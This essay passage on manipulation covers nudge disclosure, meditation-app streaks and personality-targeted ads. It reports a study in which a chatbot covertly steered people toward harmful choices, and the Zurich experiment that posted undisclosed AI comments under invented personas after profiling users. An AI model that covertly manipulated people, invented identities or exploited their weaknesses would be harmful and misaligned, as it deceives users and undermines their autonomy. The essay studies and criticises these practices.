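These results are typical. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments and found almost unanimous evidence that nudges are just as effective when disclosed. In a few studies by Yavor Paunov and colleagues, at least one of the disclosure messages increased compliance. The clearest exception among defaults with real stakes was Erik Gråd and colleagues' study of charitable giving, in which the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50% when the default was disclosed.

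Two other exceptions suggest that what the nudge promotes may matter. In an imaginary apartment purchase, disclosure weakened a default for luxury features but not one for environmentally friendly features. In another experiment, disclosure weakened the effect of a message about what other people do when the message favoured a risky lottery. Michaelsen speculates that people's reactions depend heavily on whether the nudge fits their own values and interests. Prompts that reduce cravings might therefore still work when disclosed to users who already want to cut down. If so, the case for secrecy would apply mainly to users who don't share that aim.

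The experiments would be stronger evidence if participants had understood the notices. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what the notice had disclosed. In two experiments on a preselected option, about a third of participants noticed the preselection without help, and a notice raised that share only to almost 60%. Michaelsen also points out that the researchers usually did the nudging themselves, often to get people to answer extra survey questions for no pay. Many participants came from online panels where researchers approve their work, so they had a reason to go along. One team even mentioned in its notice that following the default would help it meet its research objectives.

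Notices also vary widely in what they disclose. A review by Bruns and Paunov, which Michaelsen cites, found that researchers had disclosed nine different things under the heading of transparency. Knowing that a default exists is very different from knowing that a system has analysed your evenings for months. None of the nudges in Michaelsen's review was a message timed to an individual's weak moments, and most of the choices were low-stakes. The findings show that politely disclosing a mild nudge rarely backfires, but we can't infer from them how people would react to the full truth about a craving-reducing system.

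### Labels on an AI's tactics

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used much more pointed disclosures and got a very different result. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained the tactic and revealed the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without any labels.

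Participants rated their agreement with a statement the chatbot was trying to promote, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without labels they moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's position, and with labels they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The labels also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. But fewer than one in twenty of the participants' messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% showed no resistance.

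Several differences could explain why disclosure had a large effect here but little in the nudge experiments. The labels were specific and appeared beside the words they described, whereas people often misunderstood the nudge notices. The labels also called the tactics manipulative and exposed a harmful motive, which would make most people wary of any adviser. Smith and colleagues tested all these features together and used only harmful aims, so their experiment can't separate the effect of learning about the tactics from the effect of learning about the motive. Researchers could test this by attaching the same labels to a chatbot with a prosocial aim. Shen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots prosocial aims and, after revealing the aim, asked participants whether it was morally wrong. But someone could approve of the aim and still resent the secrecy.

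The labels were accurate because the chatbot recorded its chosen tactic before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. Outsiders would therefore struggle to label a craving-reducing system's messages. Its operator would find this easier, since the system already stores the predictions behind each message. A label could read "Sent now because you usually give in around this time". If the operator leaves it out, that is probably because it would make the message less effective.

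Telling people about an influence afterwards can affect them differently from telling them in advance or during the conversation. In Michaelsen's review, two studies found that people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they learned about it only after choosing. Other studies found no such effect when people were told beforehand. In the chatbot experiment, all participants learned the truth at the end. Both groups then rated the chatbot's advice lower than they had before, and the group without labels showed the sharper drop on three of the five measures. Trust in AI assistants generally also fell in both groups. Discovering a covert system could therefore reduce people's trust in honest ones, including an open system with the same aim.

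### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Unlike participants in a laboratory, Facebook's users in 2012 did not expect researchers to have a hidden purpose. For one week that January, the company changed the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread between users. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and the opposite happened when people saw fewer negative posts. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

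The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. This was minimal type transparency, and Forbes soon reported that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Many users were angry that the company had tried to alter their moods, and critics asked what might have happened to people who were already depressed. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

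Kramer defended the study's purpose in a public post. He said the team cared about Facebook's emotional impact and wanted to examine the common worry that seeing friends' happy posts makes people feel left out. He added that they were concerned friends' negativity might drive people away from the site. The experiment thus served both users' wellbeing and the company's interest in keeping them. Kramer apologised for how the paper described the research and conceded that its benefits might not have justified the anxiety it caused. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, apologised for poor communication but not for the experiment. Facebook introduced new review procedures that autumn.

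The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues also defended the study in *Nature*, arguing that the outcry would discourage companies from studying the effects of their products, or at least from publishing what they found. Facebook was already filtering every user's feed for commercial reasons, and that had caused much less anger, so it seems unlikely that people objected mainly to the study's purpose. They had vaguely known about the filtering, but the paper described a specific case in which a named team had done it without asking, in order to change how users felt.

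### AI comments on r/changemyview

The second case had a more clearly public-spirited purpose. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite strangers to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without revealing that an AI had written them. To tailor some of the comments, a second AI model estimated the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In their draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did.

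The researchers told the forum's moderators only after finishing the study, and the moderators informed the users in April 2025. The team admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content. They said the question was important enough to justify this, that a researcher had checked every comment before it went up, and that the study would have been impossible if users had known about it. They also argued that malicious groups could already use the same methods to influence elections, so society needed to understand them.

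This did little to calm the forum. The moderators said they would have refused permission, that members had not come there to take part in experiments, and that other researchers had studied AI persuasion without deceiving anyone. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to stop publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Before the study began, the university's ethics commission had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the commission responded to the complaint by formally warning the lead researcher, but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance. After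 the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

The university, whose job includes weighing research benefits against risks, seems to have given the good purpose some weight. The moderators and Reddit gave it little. Neither this case nor Facebook's shows how people would have reacted to the same conduct with a worse purpose, and the people who complain loudest may not be typical. Surveys of approval, discussed later, reach a wider range of people, but their respondents judge imagined influence rather than something that has already happened to them.

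Members of r/changemyview had openly asked strangers to try to change their minds, but many still objected strongly to how the Zurich comments did it. This suggests that people who want to be free of their cravings would be less likely to forgive covert methods than the designers of a craving-reducing system might hope. The comparison isn't exact, because the Zurich comments included lies about who was speaking. A system that sent only true messages would be less objectionable, although it would still conceal how and why it chose them.

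It would also leave its users less able to judge its influence independently, a problem the other cases mostly avoided. The people in Loewenstein's experiment who learned about the default afterwards could change their answers on the form. Someone who discovers that an AI has spent six months weakening their interest in videos can't undo the change in the same way. They may be glad of it, but they are judging it with the preferences the system gave them.

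## Pressure: streaks and notifications in meditation apps

Nagging and guilt trips are hard for the hidden-influence account to explain because they are done openly. Another group of definitions starts with such cases and treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Meditation apps are a good test of these definitions because many openly display a streak that resets to zero after a missed day. They also promise calm, which makes them some of the closest products on the market to a system that reduces craving.

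### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this account in their 1986 book on informed consent in medicine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, they imagine a patient who needs a drug but isn't convinced of it. The doctor could argue for the drug or force the patient to take it, but instead makes it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient, intimidated and wanting to stay on good terms, gives in. This isn't coercion, because the patient could have refused, however awkwardly. Nor did the merits of the drug persuade the patient. Faden and colleagues class such in-between cases as manipulation even though the drug is medically necessary, so on their account people can be manipulated into doing what is good for them.

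In 1992 Michael Kligman and Charles Culver added that manipulators have stopped trying to convince someone in good faith that an action fits that person's own view of the likely outcomes. They intend instead to get agreement by putting calculated pressure on what they take to be the "manipulable features" of the person's motivation. Coercion, by contrast, uses incentives that no rational person could be expected to resist.

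A library fine also puts pressure on borrowers, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. A fine gives every borrower much the same reason to return the book, whereas the doctor's displeasure works best on patients who are easily intimidated. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation, so the disgust prompt could be manipulative without putting pressure on anyone.

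Suppose someone who has meditated for 200 days in a row is falling asleep at ten to midnight when they remember they haven't done today's session. Missing it would make almost no difference to their peace of mind, but it would reset their streak to zero, so they tap through a three-minute breathing exercise with the sound off. Nobody has coerced or deceived them, but their only reason for doing the exercise tonight was one the app's designers created. If they know they would do better to sleep, they may also be making a mistake in Noggle's sense. Whether the streak also exploits a weakness depends on how much people care about the number itself.

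### What people will do for a streak

The marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch became interested in streaks at a brewery, according to UDaily's *How streaks motivate us*. Silverman's husband had been logging every craft beer he tried in an app, but he didn't bother that day because he had forgotten to do it the week before. The researchers later documented 101 apps with built-in streaks, including Duolingo and Snapchat (Medical Xpress, 2023).

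Silverman and Barasch (2022), in *On or Off Track*, ran seven studies of what people do when an app's log shows their streak as intact or broken. The studies had more than 4,000 participants in total, according to Barasch and Silverman's *Keeping consumer streaks alive*. People were more likely to continue an activity when the log showed an intact streak, regardless of what they had done. In one experiment, some participants could keep a streak going by playing either of two kinds of game, while others had to stick to one kind. Among people who had played identically, those with an intact streak were much more motivated to continue.

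Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping the streak becomes a goal in its own right, so someone who misses a day fails at both the activity and the streak. The difference between intact and broken streaks was larger when people blamed themselves for the break, and smaller when they could "repair" it. However, comparing intact streaks with broken ones doesn't show whether people practise more over a year or two with a streak than with no counter. A streak may increase practice on most days but lead the user to quit the app when it breaks.

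Real users of a language-learning app also cared about the record. After losing a streak, they tended to start a new language instead of building a new streak in the old one, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Broken Records* (2023). A few apps let people repair a streak by paying or watching advertisements. Barasch pointed out that those who pay are buying "a digital badge that is entirely inconsequential". Someone who pays to keep a missed day off the record cares about the number even when it is false. This is good evidence that streaks can exploit a weakness, though few people would find streaks impossible to resist, which is what Rudinow's condition strictly requires.

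A streak also doesn't need a large reward to motivate people. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour, describes six preregistered studies of paid work. People completed more tasks when their pay rose with each run of consecutive tasks than when they received larger, steady payments. The researchers suggest that the runs made people more committed to earning as much as possible.

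GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tested what happens when streak counters disappear. Until May 2016, every profile showed the user's current and longest runs of daily contributions. GitHub then removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers before and after the change. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017.

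Developers had also been making token contributions. In the year before the change, people on runs of 60 days or more made only one contribution on 36% of days, and on over 40% of days towards the end of a run. The overall figure was 32% in the following year. These single contributions look similar to playing a breathing exercise on mute at midnight to keep a streak. One of the largest drops in streaks in three years came right after GitHub removed the counters, but the study had no control group, so other changes at GitHub may have helped cause it.

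### Reminders and guilt

If a user asks for a message at eight every morning, "Time to meditate" puts no more pressure on them than an alarm clock. Talekar and Xia (2025), in *Meditation, Mediated*, went through Headspace, a meditation app with over 60 million members, from registration to closing the app. They found customisable notifications, daily reminders, goal-setting and a streak counter. In their classification, the customisable notifications encourage people to use the app, but the daily prompts demand it.

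Wording can turn a reminder into nagging. *Baby, Please Don't Break the Streak*, a January 2026 essay from the Institute of Network Cultures, describes how an app's messages change when a user stays away. They begin with a cheerful "Ready to learn?", move on to "We haven't seen you in a while…" and a warning that the streak is in danger, and end with "These reminders don't seem to be working". These messages are much like the doctor's displeasure, except that nobody is actually upset.

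The essay also describes Forest, an app for people who want to use their phones less. The user sets a timer, and a virtual tree starts to grow. If the user touches the phone before the timer ends, the tree dies and its remains stay in the garden. Forest is a simple, transparent craving-reducing system. A dead cartoon tree isn't a reason to leave a phone alone, so the app works partly by making people feel guilty about something unimportant. On the pressure account, this could count as mild manipulation, although people who install Forest generally want its help.

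Reminders and streaks haven't solved meditation apps' main problem, which is that people stop using them. *Identifying Common Patterns in the Time of Day of Mindfulness Meditation* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 10% of health-app users stayed engaged over time. *Time of Day Preferences and Daily Temporal Consistency* (Berardi, Fowers and colleagues, 2023) analysed 899,071 sessions by nearly 15,000 users of Calm who had used the app at least eight times in their first two months. Their chance of meditating on a given day started at just over 50% and fell by two thirds within 180 days.

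Notifications may even make it harder to form a meditation habit. A habit forms when a familiar cue comes to trigger a behaviour without much thought. If the cue is always a message from the app, the user may learn to respond to the phone and stop meditating when the messages stop. Berardi and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test it. They found that people who meditated at varying times of day kept using Calm for longer, although those who meditated at regular times did more sessions in their sixth and seventh months.

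*Using Personalized Anchors to Establish Routine Meditation Practice With a Mobile App* (Stecher, Sullivan and Huberty, 2021) tested cues outside the phone. The study asked one group of Calm subscribers to meditate each morning after finishing in the bathroom, asked a second to attach meditation to a daily routine of their choice, and gave a third no such advice. All three groups got a daily reminder for eight weeks, then none for another eight. During the reminder period, the odds of meditating fell by about 4% a day, which would leave them at roughly a tenth of their starting level after eight weeks. After the reminders stopped, the decline slowed significantly in the bathroom group.

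The people who kept most closely to their routine during the first eight weeks persisted best, though they may have been more determined to begin with. The final analysis covered only 101 people, and because everyone received reminders, the trial can't show how much the reminders helped. Even so, the results give little support to the claim that only constant prompting will keep people meditating.

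### Badges and other people's numbers

Badges seem to have short-lived effects. Moldon and colleagues cite earlier research on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where users changed their behaviour markedly when they were close to earning a badge and went back to their old habits soon afterwards.

A streak count that other people can see adds social pressure. Moldon and colleagues measured how much GitHub users with streaks clustered together in the site's social network, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the year after GitHub removed the counters, clustering fell from 0.079 to 0.055 for people with streaks of at least 15 days, but didn't fall for those who had managed only eight. Developers had apparently been copying one another's longer streaks, and did so less once they could no longer see them.

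On Snapchat and TikTok, two friends can share a streak, and either can end it for both. The Institute of Network Cultures essay reports stories of people blocking friends of many years for breaking one. These are only anecdotes, but a shared streak resembles the doctor's case more closely than a private one does, because breaking it may upset a real person.

### Pursuing calm with the tools of engagement

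Designers of meditation apps know they are using the same tools as the apps their users want to escape. The ethnographer Rebecca Jablonsky spent 18 months attending industry events and interviewed 17 managers and designers and 21 users, as Nisbet explains in *The multitasking meditator*. Many in the industry believed they were using the addictive properties of phones for a healthier purpose. One, who had worked on a meditation headband, called this "attention activism". A former lead designer at Headspace admitted to Jablonsky that relying on notifications was a bit hypocritical, but said the notifications pulled people in to help them, not to waste their time. Someone could defend the craving-reducing system in the same way.

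Many of the users complained that social media was addictive but overlooked their own compulsive use of meditation apps. One woman bought a pack of thirty Headspace meditations and binged on them as she did on television. She then tried meditating alone once a week, and gave up. Several people blamed themselves when meditation didn't seem to work. Others were more discerning. One preferred a plain timer because she thought practising without a guide was real meditation. Jablonsky concludes that the apps lead people to reinterpret distracted and compulsive behaviour as mindful.

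People can benefit from a meditation app even if they use it less than prescribed. In *Impacts of the Mindfulness Meditation Mobile App Calm on Undergraduate Students' Sleep* (2025), a pilot trial, students who used Calm for 30 days became less stressed and anxious and slept better than a control group, although they did only 54% of what the researchers had prescribed. If half the sessions are enough, there is less reason to frighten people about missing one. More use isn't always better. In *Long-term effects of combined mindfulness intervention and app intervention* (2024), stress symptoms worsened more among students who used the app 7Mind more, while those who did more formal practice at home improved. The app may not have caused the worsening, since stress may have led some students to open it more often.

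Mindfulness teachers have a different complaint. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2020), in *From Ancient Contemplative Practice to the App Store*, coded 370 Android apps that mentioned mindfulness. Nearly half promised relaxation and nearly half less stress or anxiety, but only about 15% promised social benefits such as compassion. The researchers used 16 of the apps in depth and found progress bars, badges and invitations to compare daily streaks. They showed mock-ups of such features to 15 American teachers from therapeutic, Buddhist and yogic traditions.

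The teachers disagreed about whether streaks and badges would help beginners. Some expected a useful initial boost, and others feared that people would lose interest in meditation for its own sake. Many also thought these features contradicted what they taught, since mindfulness trains people to accept the present moment without judging it. One Buddhist teacher said nobody can pay attention to a meditation while thinking about another student's 37 straight days and their own three. Teachers thought the same comparison might work well in a fitness or language app, so they weren't objecting to pressure in general. In a meditation app, though, a streak can bring people back each day and still undermine their practice. Lukoff and colleagues say such features lack coherence, meaning that they don't fit the principles behind the technology.

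*Buddhist-inspired Self-tracking Apps* (McGuire, 2020) describes apps that avoid most of this pressure. A centre for ethics at MIT developed Mitra, in which users choose three values and three emotions and rate them from 0 to 10 each day. Users decide whether and when to receive prompts, and they can't share their results. The developers expected them to open the app only once or twice a day. Another app, Stop, Breathe & Think, asks users how they feel and suggests a meditation to match.

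Calm, by contrast, told new users to allow notifications to "fully experience" the app, and within twenty minutes emailed them to "hurry" for a discount that expired in a day. McGuire compares the designs of these apps, not how well they work. College students who tried the two simpler apps said they reflected more, and some who had chosen family as a value phoned their parents more often. But they also found the apps unengaging, which could make people give up sooner.

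### Attachment to the streak

A user desperate to extend a 200-day streak is craving, in the Buddhist sense, something they will eventually lose. If the app gets people to meditate by making them cling to a number, it may leave them with one more attachment. Similarly, if a system designed to reduce cravings displayed "Evenings without videos: 41", the user might lose interest in the videos but start worrying about keeping up the count.

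Defenders of streaks can reply that a streak is a temporary aid. In one of the Buddha's parables, a man builds a raft to cross a river and has no reason to carry it once he is across. Similarly, a beginner who meditates to earn a badge may come to want the practice itself, a desire Buddhists consider wholesome. The Institute of Network Cultures essay gives a secular version of this reply, comparing a streak to a crutch for people who are exhausted or have ADHD. The teachers in Lukoff and colleagues' study also gave beginners plenty of support, such as music and spoken guidance, but gradually withdrew it so students could learn to guide themselves. One teacher worried that app users never move on to practising without such support.

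Unlike this kind of scaffolding, a streak becomes harder to give up the longer someone relies on it. Losing a 300-day streak can hurt much more than losing a 3-day one. Tenzin Priyadarshi, who directs the centre behind Mitra, told McGuire that meditation apps get people to carry the raft on their backs. Designers could make a streak fade, for example by counting weeks instead of days after the first month and stopping the count after the third. Lukoff and colleagues suggest an exercise in which an app ranks users by how often they practise, then arbitrarily reverses the ranking a week later to make them ask why they wanted to be at the top.

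The two views predict different outcomes when a streak is removed. If the streak was scaffolding, people should keep practising and worry less about missing a day. If it created a new attachment, they should practise less, perhaps less than people who never had a streak, or become attached to another number. Moldon and colleagues found signs of both among some 1,600 developers who had signed up for challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up as soon as GitHub removed the streak counters. Others still reached 100 days, possibly with the help of a journal that came with the challenge, but many of these stopped before day 105, apparently because they still needed a target.

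*Combining Behavioral Economics–Based Incentives With the Anchoring Strategy* sets out a plan to vary financial rewards and self-monitoring messages for eight weeks, then withdraw them and track people's meditation for another eight. A trial of streaks could follow the same plan, but it tracks meditation through the app, so someone who had learned to meditate without the phone would look like a dropout, even though this is the outcome defenders of the scaffolding reply hope for. A better test would randomly give some users a streak and later remove it, give others no streak at all, and ask everyone about practice without the phone. It should also ask how they feel after missing a day, because someone who meditates every morning for years but panics over one missed session hasn't become less attached.

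### Choosing a streak

A patient might ask their doctor to be stern with them if they skip their pills. The doctor's displeasure would still put pressure on the patient, but at the patient's request. Similarly, people who switch on a streak, or install Forest knowing that the tree can die, have decided in advance to make it harder for themselves to give in to temptation later. GitHub's users had made no such decision, because the counters were on every profile. A streak that is on by default may also suit many people, but their leaving it on is weak evidence of that, since people often don't notice defaults or get around to changing them.

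Choosing a streak on the first day doesn't mean consenting to everything that follows. By day 200, switching it off may mean losing a record that didn't exist when the user agreed to it, and a user who accepted a counter hasn't thereby agreed to messages that make people feel guilty. An open system could let users hide the counter without erasing it and pause it for free when they are ill, and it could ask them every month whether they still want it. Commercial apps have less reason to make leaving easy, since many depend on subscriptions. If users can easily drop the streak, they are mostly putting pressure on themselves, and it would be odd to say the app is manipulating them. A default streak that punishes people for leaving is harder to defend. Even if it makes them calmer, the benefit doesn't rule out manipulation, since the patient in Faden and colleagues' example needed the drug too.

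## Exploiting vulnerabilities, and messages matched to personality

Rudinow's point that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a weakness was part of a broader definition. He first said that people attempt to manipulate someone if they try to influence that person by deception, by pressure or "by playing on a supposed weakness", then dropped pressure as a separate item. Several later philosophers have used similar either-or definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such definitions don't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common, but we can still test the weakness condition on its own.

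The word "supposed" matters for software that works from predictions. If a betting company's app infers that a user has been drinking and offers them a wager, the company has tried to play on a weakness even if the user is sober. The definition also leaves out the influencer's aim. Both the engagement system and the craving-reducing system choose the minute when a user is tired, so both seem to play on the tiredness. Whether they do depends on what counts as a weakness and what it means to play on one.

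### Weaknesses, traits and circumstances

In Rudinow's best-known example, a malingerer wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He tricks a police officer into believing he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to the hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The Stanford entry describes what the malingerer does to her as "gaming the system".

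If the malingerer exploited a weakness of hers, it was her position, since the rules left her no room to use her judgement. So a weakness need not be a flaw in someone's mind or character. The Stanford entry suggests that people may be easier to manipulate when they have little social or political power, or when they are desperate for money, company or comfort. Although the law gives special protection to some vulnerable groups, almost anyone can be vulnerable for a short time.

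Most personality traits are not weaknesses in this sense. An extravert who accepts a dinner invitation because it sounds fun is doing something extraverts enjoy. A trait becomes a weakness in relation to a particular choice when it makes the person likely to do something they would reject on reflection, or makes it unusually hard for them to refuse. For example, the same extravert may buy a timeshare because they can't bear to end a friendly conversation with the salesperson.

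People can also take account of a weakness without exploiting it. Suppose you often forget things. A friend who knows this texts you an hour before you meet, while a gym that knows it renews your membership automatically and counts on you forgetting to cancel. One rough test is to imagine that you no longer have the weakness. The gym would lose the money it was counting on, but your friend would still get what they wanted, which was for you to turn up.

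### Lonely at one in the morning

Suppose both systems can tell that a user is lonely at one in the morning. The user has opened the same conversation four times without writing anything and is scrolling through photographs from an old job. The engagement system offers a half-price month with an AI companion, with the line "Luna is awake and would love to talk". The craving-reducing system sends "Nights like this can be hard. Try this breathing exercise, then leave the phone in the kitchen." The user would probably ignore either message on a cheerful afternoon.

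If the user weren't lonely, the engagement system's sale would probably fail. The craving-reducing system's soothing message would be unnecessary, because the user would already be asleep, as its designers wanted. By this test, the engagement system exploits the loneliness and the craving-reducing system accommodates it. This is one of the better arguments for calling the craving-reducing system less manipulative, and it doesn't assume that a good aim excuses everything.

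But the argument depends on the wording of the message. Suppose the craving-reducing system learns that lonely people respond to affection, and sends "I worry about you. Please put the phone down, for me." The user obeys because, at that hour, they would do a lot for anyone who sounded fond of them. The aim is still to get them to sleep, but the plan now relies on their loneliness as much as the sale did. Selling something to a lonely person isn't always exploitation either. At one in the morning, a local choir might show the user an advert for its Thursday rehearsals, which charge a fee. The choir would be offering company, which the user needs, and they could decide the next day.

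The engagement system's operator can profit if the loneliness continues, by selling another month of Luna to someone who is still lonely in March. The craving-reducing system doesn't gain from continued loneliness, but its training may not push it to help either. The scoring sketched earlier rewarded it for weakening the urge to check the phone, not for making the user less lonely. Finding friends might eventually weaken that urge, but an affectionate message will weaken it the same night. According to the Stanford entry, tactics such as gaslighting can leave people more vulnerable to further manipulation. Someone who comes to rely on the system's affection could become more vulnerable too, even though each message helped them sleep.

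### Working out someone's personality from their Likes

Advertisers can also fit messages to lasting traits, rather than passing states like loneliness, which is called psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) contrast two possible uses in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. An advertiser could advertise online casinos to people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. A health service could find highly neurotic people with early signs of depression and offer them professional advice or self-help books. Both would use personality to find people at risk, but by the test of imagining the weakness gone, the casino exploits them while the health service accommodates them.

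Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The usual way to measure them is a questionnaire, which is impractical for millions of strangers. Matz and colleagues used a shortcut based on what people had "liked" on Facebook:

1. Between 2007 and 2012, an app called myPersonality let Facebook users take personality tests, and encouraged them to share their profile data.
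2. For each Like, such as "Lady Gaga", the researchers averaged the test scores of the users who had it. For the first experiment they had averages for 65,536 Likes.
3. They kept Likes with at least 400 users whose average was close to neutral on the other four traits, and picked those with the highest and lowest extraversion. "Making People Laugh" indicated extraverts, and "Stargate" and "Computers" indicated introverts.
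4. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose an audience by personality, but it did let them choose one by interests. The researchers entered the selected Likes as interests.
5. Designers wrote separate ads for each end of the trait.

This is a crude way to identify personality. The Likes chosen for extraverts had an average extraversion score about half a standard deviation above the mean, and the average for those chosen for introverts was only a fifth of a standard deviation below it, so many people in the "introverted" audience must have been fairly sociable. The inference is much better with more data. According to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, an algorithm given 300 of a person's Likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can.

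### The Facebook advertising experiments

Matz and colleagues ran three campaigns. In the first, British women aged 18 to 40 saw a beauty retailer's ads in either an introverted or an extraverted style. The second advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. The third promoted a bubble-shooting game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. The researchers tested the company's usual text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", against "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

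| Campaign | People reached | Result with matched ads, per 100,000 reached | Result with mismatched or standard ads, per 100,000 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | 15 purchases | 10 purchases |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 661 installs | 507 installs |
| Bubble-shooting game | 534,250 | 374 installs | 324 installs |

Women who saw a matching beauty ad were about one and a half times as likely to buy something, which meant roughly five more purchases for every 100,000 women reached. The matching ads didn't attract more clicks. The effect in the crossword campaign came almost entirely from people low in openness, who installed the app at a rate of 0.96% after the matching ad and 0.41% after the other one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the ad that didn't match, though the difference could easily be chance.

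The game ad shows how easily a message matched to a personality trait can also appeal to a weakness. Its designers meant it to suit introverts, but "Hard day?" would also appeal to anyone who was tired. If a sale depends on the buyer being tired at eleven at night, the ad looks more like the offer of Luna than like advertising in a style that introverts prefer.

These results depend on who saw the ads. A proper experiment would have randomly assigned an ad to each member of an audience. Facebook instead fills each ad space through an automated auction, which favours ads that the system predicts the user will respond to. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data*, give the example of a landscaping company that runs one ad about sustainability and another about beautiful gardens. The platform may show the first mostly to people who like the outdoors and the second mostly to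 people who like home decor. If the first ad does better, the company can't tell whether it was the better ad or reached keener customers.

Dean Eckles and colleagues raised this objection to the 2017 experiments in 2018. The crossword campaign suggests uneven delivery, since the ad for open-minded people reached 29,277 people in its intended audience but only 8,926 in the other. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that Facebook's algorithms could distort field studies in general but thought they probably didn't explain these results. A bias that favoured one beauty ad over the other everywhere couldn't explain why each ad sold more to its intended audience. But if the delivery system found keener buyers for some combinations of ad and audience than for others, it could produce the same pattern even if matching ads to personality had no effect.

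More recent evidence shows the problem is common. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), a team that included several employees of Facebook's owner, Meta, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared different campaigns. In 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Meta's other kind of test compares people who are eligible to see an ad with a control group from whom Meta withholds it. Across 3,204 of those tests, only 0.16% of comparisons crossed the threshold. The team also found no imbalance in a small number of ad comparisons where advertisers had kept all the campaign settings identical, so researchers can greatly reduce the problem if they plan for it.

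Burtch and colleagues point out that uneven delivery is intentional and useful to advertisers, who want to know how a campaign will perform in practice. But exploitation is still a concern if the algorithm produced the extra sales, because it would have done so by finding the people most likely to respond to each ad. Some of them may respond because they are lonely, tired or short of money. An AI could therefore exploit vulnerabilities that nobody had named or measured.

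### Saving, giving and exercising

Psychological targeting can also promote things that people already want to do, such as saving money. Matz, Gladstone and Farrokhnia published two studies of saving in 2023. In the first, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,447 people in the UK and compared their savings goals with their Big Five scores. People whose goals fitted their personality better reported having more savings. The researchers ran 48 versions of the analysis, because a single version might have produced this result by luck, and the result held in all of them.

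A survey like this can't show that the fit caused the saving. Perhaps people with money to spare are freer to choose goals they enjoy. The second study was therefore a field experiment that tested whether a fitting goal still helps when it comes from someone else. The participants were 6,056 low-income users of an American savings app, who were encouraged to save $100 in a month. Matz, Gladstone and Farrokhnia conclude that people save more successfully when their goals fit their traits. This is the closest evidence here to a craving-reducing system, because it concerns actual saving and a change that most users would welcome. But someone on a low income may have to put off a bill to save $100 in a month, and matching the message to their personality doesn't help them judge whether they should.

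The evidence on charity is more mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Each person read six social media posts for cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a very different kind of person, so an older religious conservative might see a post aimed at young secular liberals. People wrote half of the posts, and an AI model wrote the rest.

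Posts by the AI raised slightly more money in both experiments. Matching posts to readers' personalities helped in the second experiment. In the first, the clearest effect of personalisation was that posts aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse. Readers didn't know the posts were tailored, so the mismatched posts probably did worse because of their content, not because readers resented being profiled. A craving-reducing system that misjudges its users could therefore do worse than one that makes no guesses about them.

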